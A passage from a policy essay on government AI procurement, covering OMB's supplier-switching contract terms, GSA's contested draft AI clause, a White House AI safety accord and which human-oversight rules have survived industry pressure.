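In a second memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) tells agencies to write contracts that keep the cost of changing suppliers from becoming prohibitive. The terms can require the supplier to pass on its knowledge, provide data and models in a form that another company can use, give the agency rights to code written under the contract, and publish clear prices. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should start arranging the transfer immediately.

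The manufacturer could have used the same terms. If its supplier had agreed three years ago to keep the purchasing records in a common format, the directors could now leave that supplier at lower cost. They could also copy OMB's testing rules, which require that agencies be able to evaluate a system regularly, using test data that resemble real work and that the supplier cannot see. Vought also encourages agencies to require suppliers to restore the previous version if a new one performs badly.

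These terms protect the ability to rotate but do not require rotation. Agencies should decide in advance, where practicable, what would lead them to stop using a system. Vought mentions changes in cost, the agency's needs, what the supplier asks for and the model's performance. The list omits length of service and the agency's dependence on the system, so a system that stayed cheap and accurate could remain in place indefinitely.

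The memorandum also leaves out national security systems and common commercial products with built-in AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses without the agency asking for it. An agency could therefore gain influence over its official AI supplier while coming to depend on another model that a consultant uses to produce its reports.

The policy is also easy to change. Vought's memorandum replaced one from 2024, and a later director could replace his without a vote in Congress. Contracts are more durable, because a supplier that has signed an agreement to hand over an agency's data must still do so after the policy changes.

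### When the customer wants fewer limits

Agencies can change suppliers' behaviour without an economy-wide law because they are large customers. Suppose an AI supplier makes $100 million in profit a year, including $15 million from federal agencies, and the agencies require it to let customers take their records elsewhere. Agreeing would cost the supplier $4 million a year, since some customers would leave, but refusing would cost it $15 million, so it will agree. Once it has built the tools for moving records, it may offer them to the manufacturer too.

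But the same $15 million gives agencies power to demand fewer limits. Suppose the supplier forbids customers to let its system approve payments without a person, and this restriction is worth $6 million a year to the supplier because it prevents lawsuits and attracts cautious clients. If the agencies refuse to buy a system with that restriction, the supplier is better off dropping it for them.

In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed to use its power in this way. Its draft contract clause followed the government's break with Anthropic, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes. The clause would have required contractors to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts explains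 that it would have overridden a supplier's own safety policies.

The clause would also have affected companies that never dealt with the government directly. In Baker Botts's example, a 200-employee company sells the Department of Veterans Affairs a document analysis tool built on another developer's model. The company would have to certify that the developer complied with the whole clause, although it had accepted the developer's standard terms with a click and could not negotiate them.

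After contractors objected, GSA extended the time for comments and left the clause out of its next contract update. It issued a revised draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft scaled back the sweeping licence and gave suppliers notice and a chance to fix a violation before GSA could end a contract for cause. The draft also replaced a proposed ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models.

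The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence in August but still wanted GSA to clarify the clause and phase it in. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) says GSA might adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or as a deviation from its existing regulations.

Industry lobbying weakened the nursing home rule, but here it helped protect suppliers' freedom to limit their own systems. The contractors had commercial reasons to lobby, including control of their intellectual property, and did not need to care about influence accumulation. Their success so far also suggests that many suppliers objecting together can limit a large buyer's power. Anthropic had resisted a similar demand from the Pentagon mostly alone, and lost its contracts.

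An agency that refuses a supplier's authority cap can still set its own. Its contract could allow any lawful government use but require an official to approve every payment above $50,000 and keep records that inspectors can check. If the agency removed the supplier's limits without adding its own, each department would decide for itself how much authority to delegate, under whatever pressure it faced to save time.

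### A promise signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed California's employment law, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press.

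The accord may still have some effect. An auditor could find problems that a company had missed, and a public signature makes it more embarrassing for the company to ignore them. Of the four tests of a commitment device, the accord does best on coverage. It includes several direct rivals, unlike Anthropic's original pledge to pause, but it leaves out foreign developers. A company that broke its promise would face no fine, and Trump could lose interest or change his mind.

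It also concerns companies that develop AI, although most influence would accumulate among their customers. The manufacturer did not sign anything. A developer with excellent internal controls could still sell the manufacturer a purchasing system with no spending limit, and neither the auditor nor the board committee would be required to check whether the manufacturer still employed any buyers.

California's law is much narrower than the accord, but prosecutors can enforce it. A company that signed the accord and employs people in California will have to obey the state's limit on dismissals, whether or not it still considers itself morally bound by the accord.

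### Which rules survived

Four of these rules have faced a serious challenge, a deadline or both.

| Rule | In force when the pressure came? | Who could relax it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots on European airliners | Yes | EU authorities, if one pilot proves as safe | Unchanged |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in the EU | No | EU lawmakers | Postponed by 12 or 16 months |
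| Minimum nursing hours in US nursing homes | No | Congress, the courts or CMS | Repealed |
| Minimum practices for high-impact AI in US agencies | Just taking effect | Each agency's own AI officer, by waiver | In force, with some agencies late |

Rules seem most fragile after lawmakers adopt them but before anyone has to comply, when companies can already estimate the expense and nobody has yet benefited. Spain, for example, repealed its auditor rotation rule before the first compulsory change. A long preparation period makes a rule easier to pass and gives companies time to comply, but it also gives opponents more time to get the rule repealed.

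Canada and Singapore ended or suspended auditor rotation after years of using it, so a rule that is already in force may still not last. Old rules may also last because they cost little to follow or because everyone has adapted to them, and four cases are too few to separate these explanations. California's law has not taken effect and DORA has applied for less than two years, so neither provides much evidence about how long such rules last.

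Who can relax a rule also seems to matter. An airline cannot exempt itself from carrying a second pilot, but a US agency's AI officer can waive a requirement for a system that the officer's colleagues want to keep. Publishing the waivers reduces the risk of abuse, but an official in another agency would have less reason to grant them.

None of these rules requires an organisation to replace an AI system on a schedule. The closest provisions, DORA's exit plans and OMB's terms on changing suppliers, let the organisation that depends on the system decide whether to replace it. Lawmakers who wanted to make rotation mandatory would have few existing rules to build on, and their main precedent would be auditor rotation, which has a mixed record.

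Fallback staffing looks easier to protect if lawmakers act while companies still have the staff. They could start with companies that already have experienced people, put the rule into effect within months, and exempt a company only after an independent test with the AI system switched off. In the first year, the manufacturer would pay only for the test and the salaries it was already paying.
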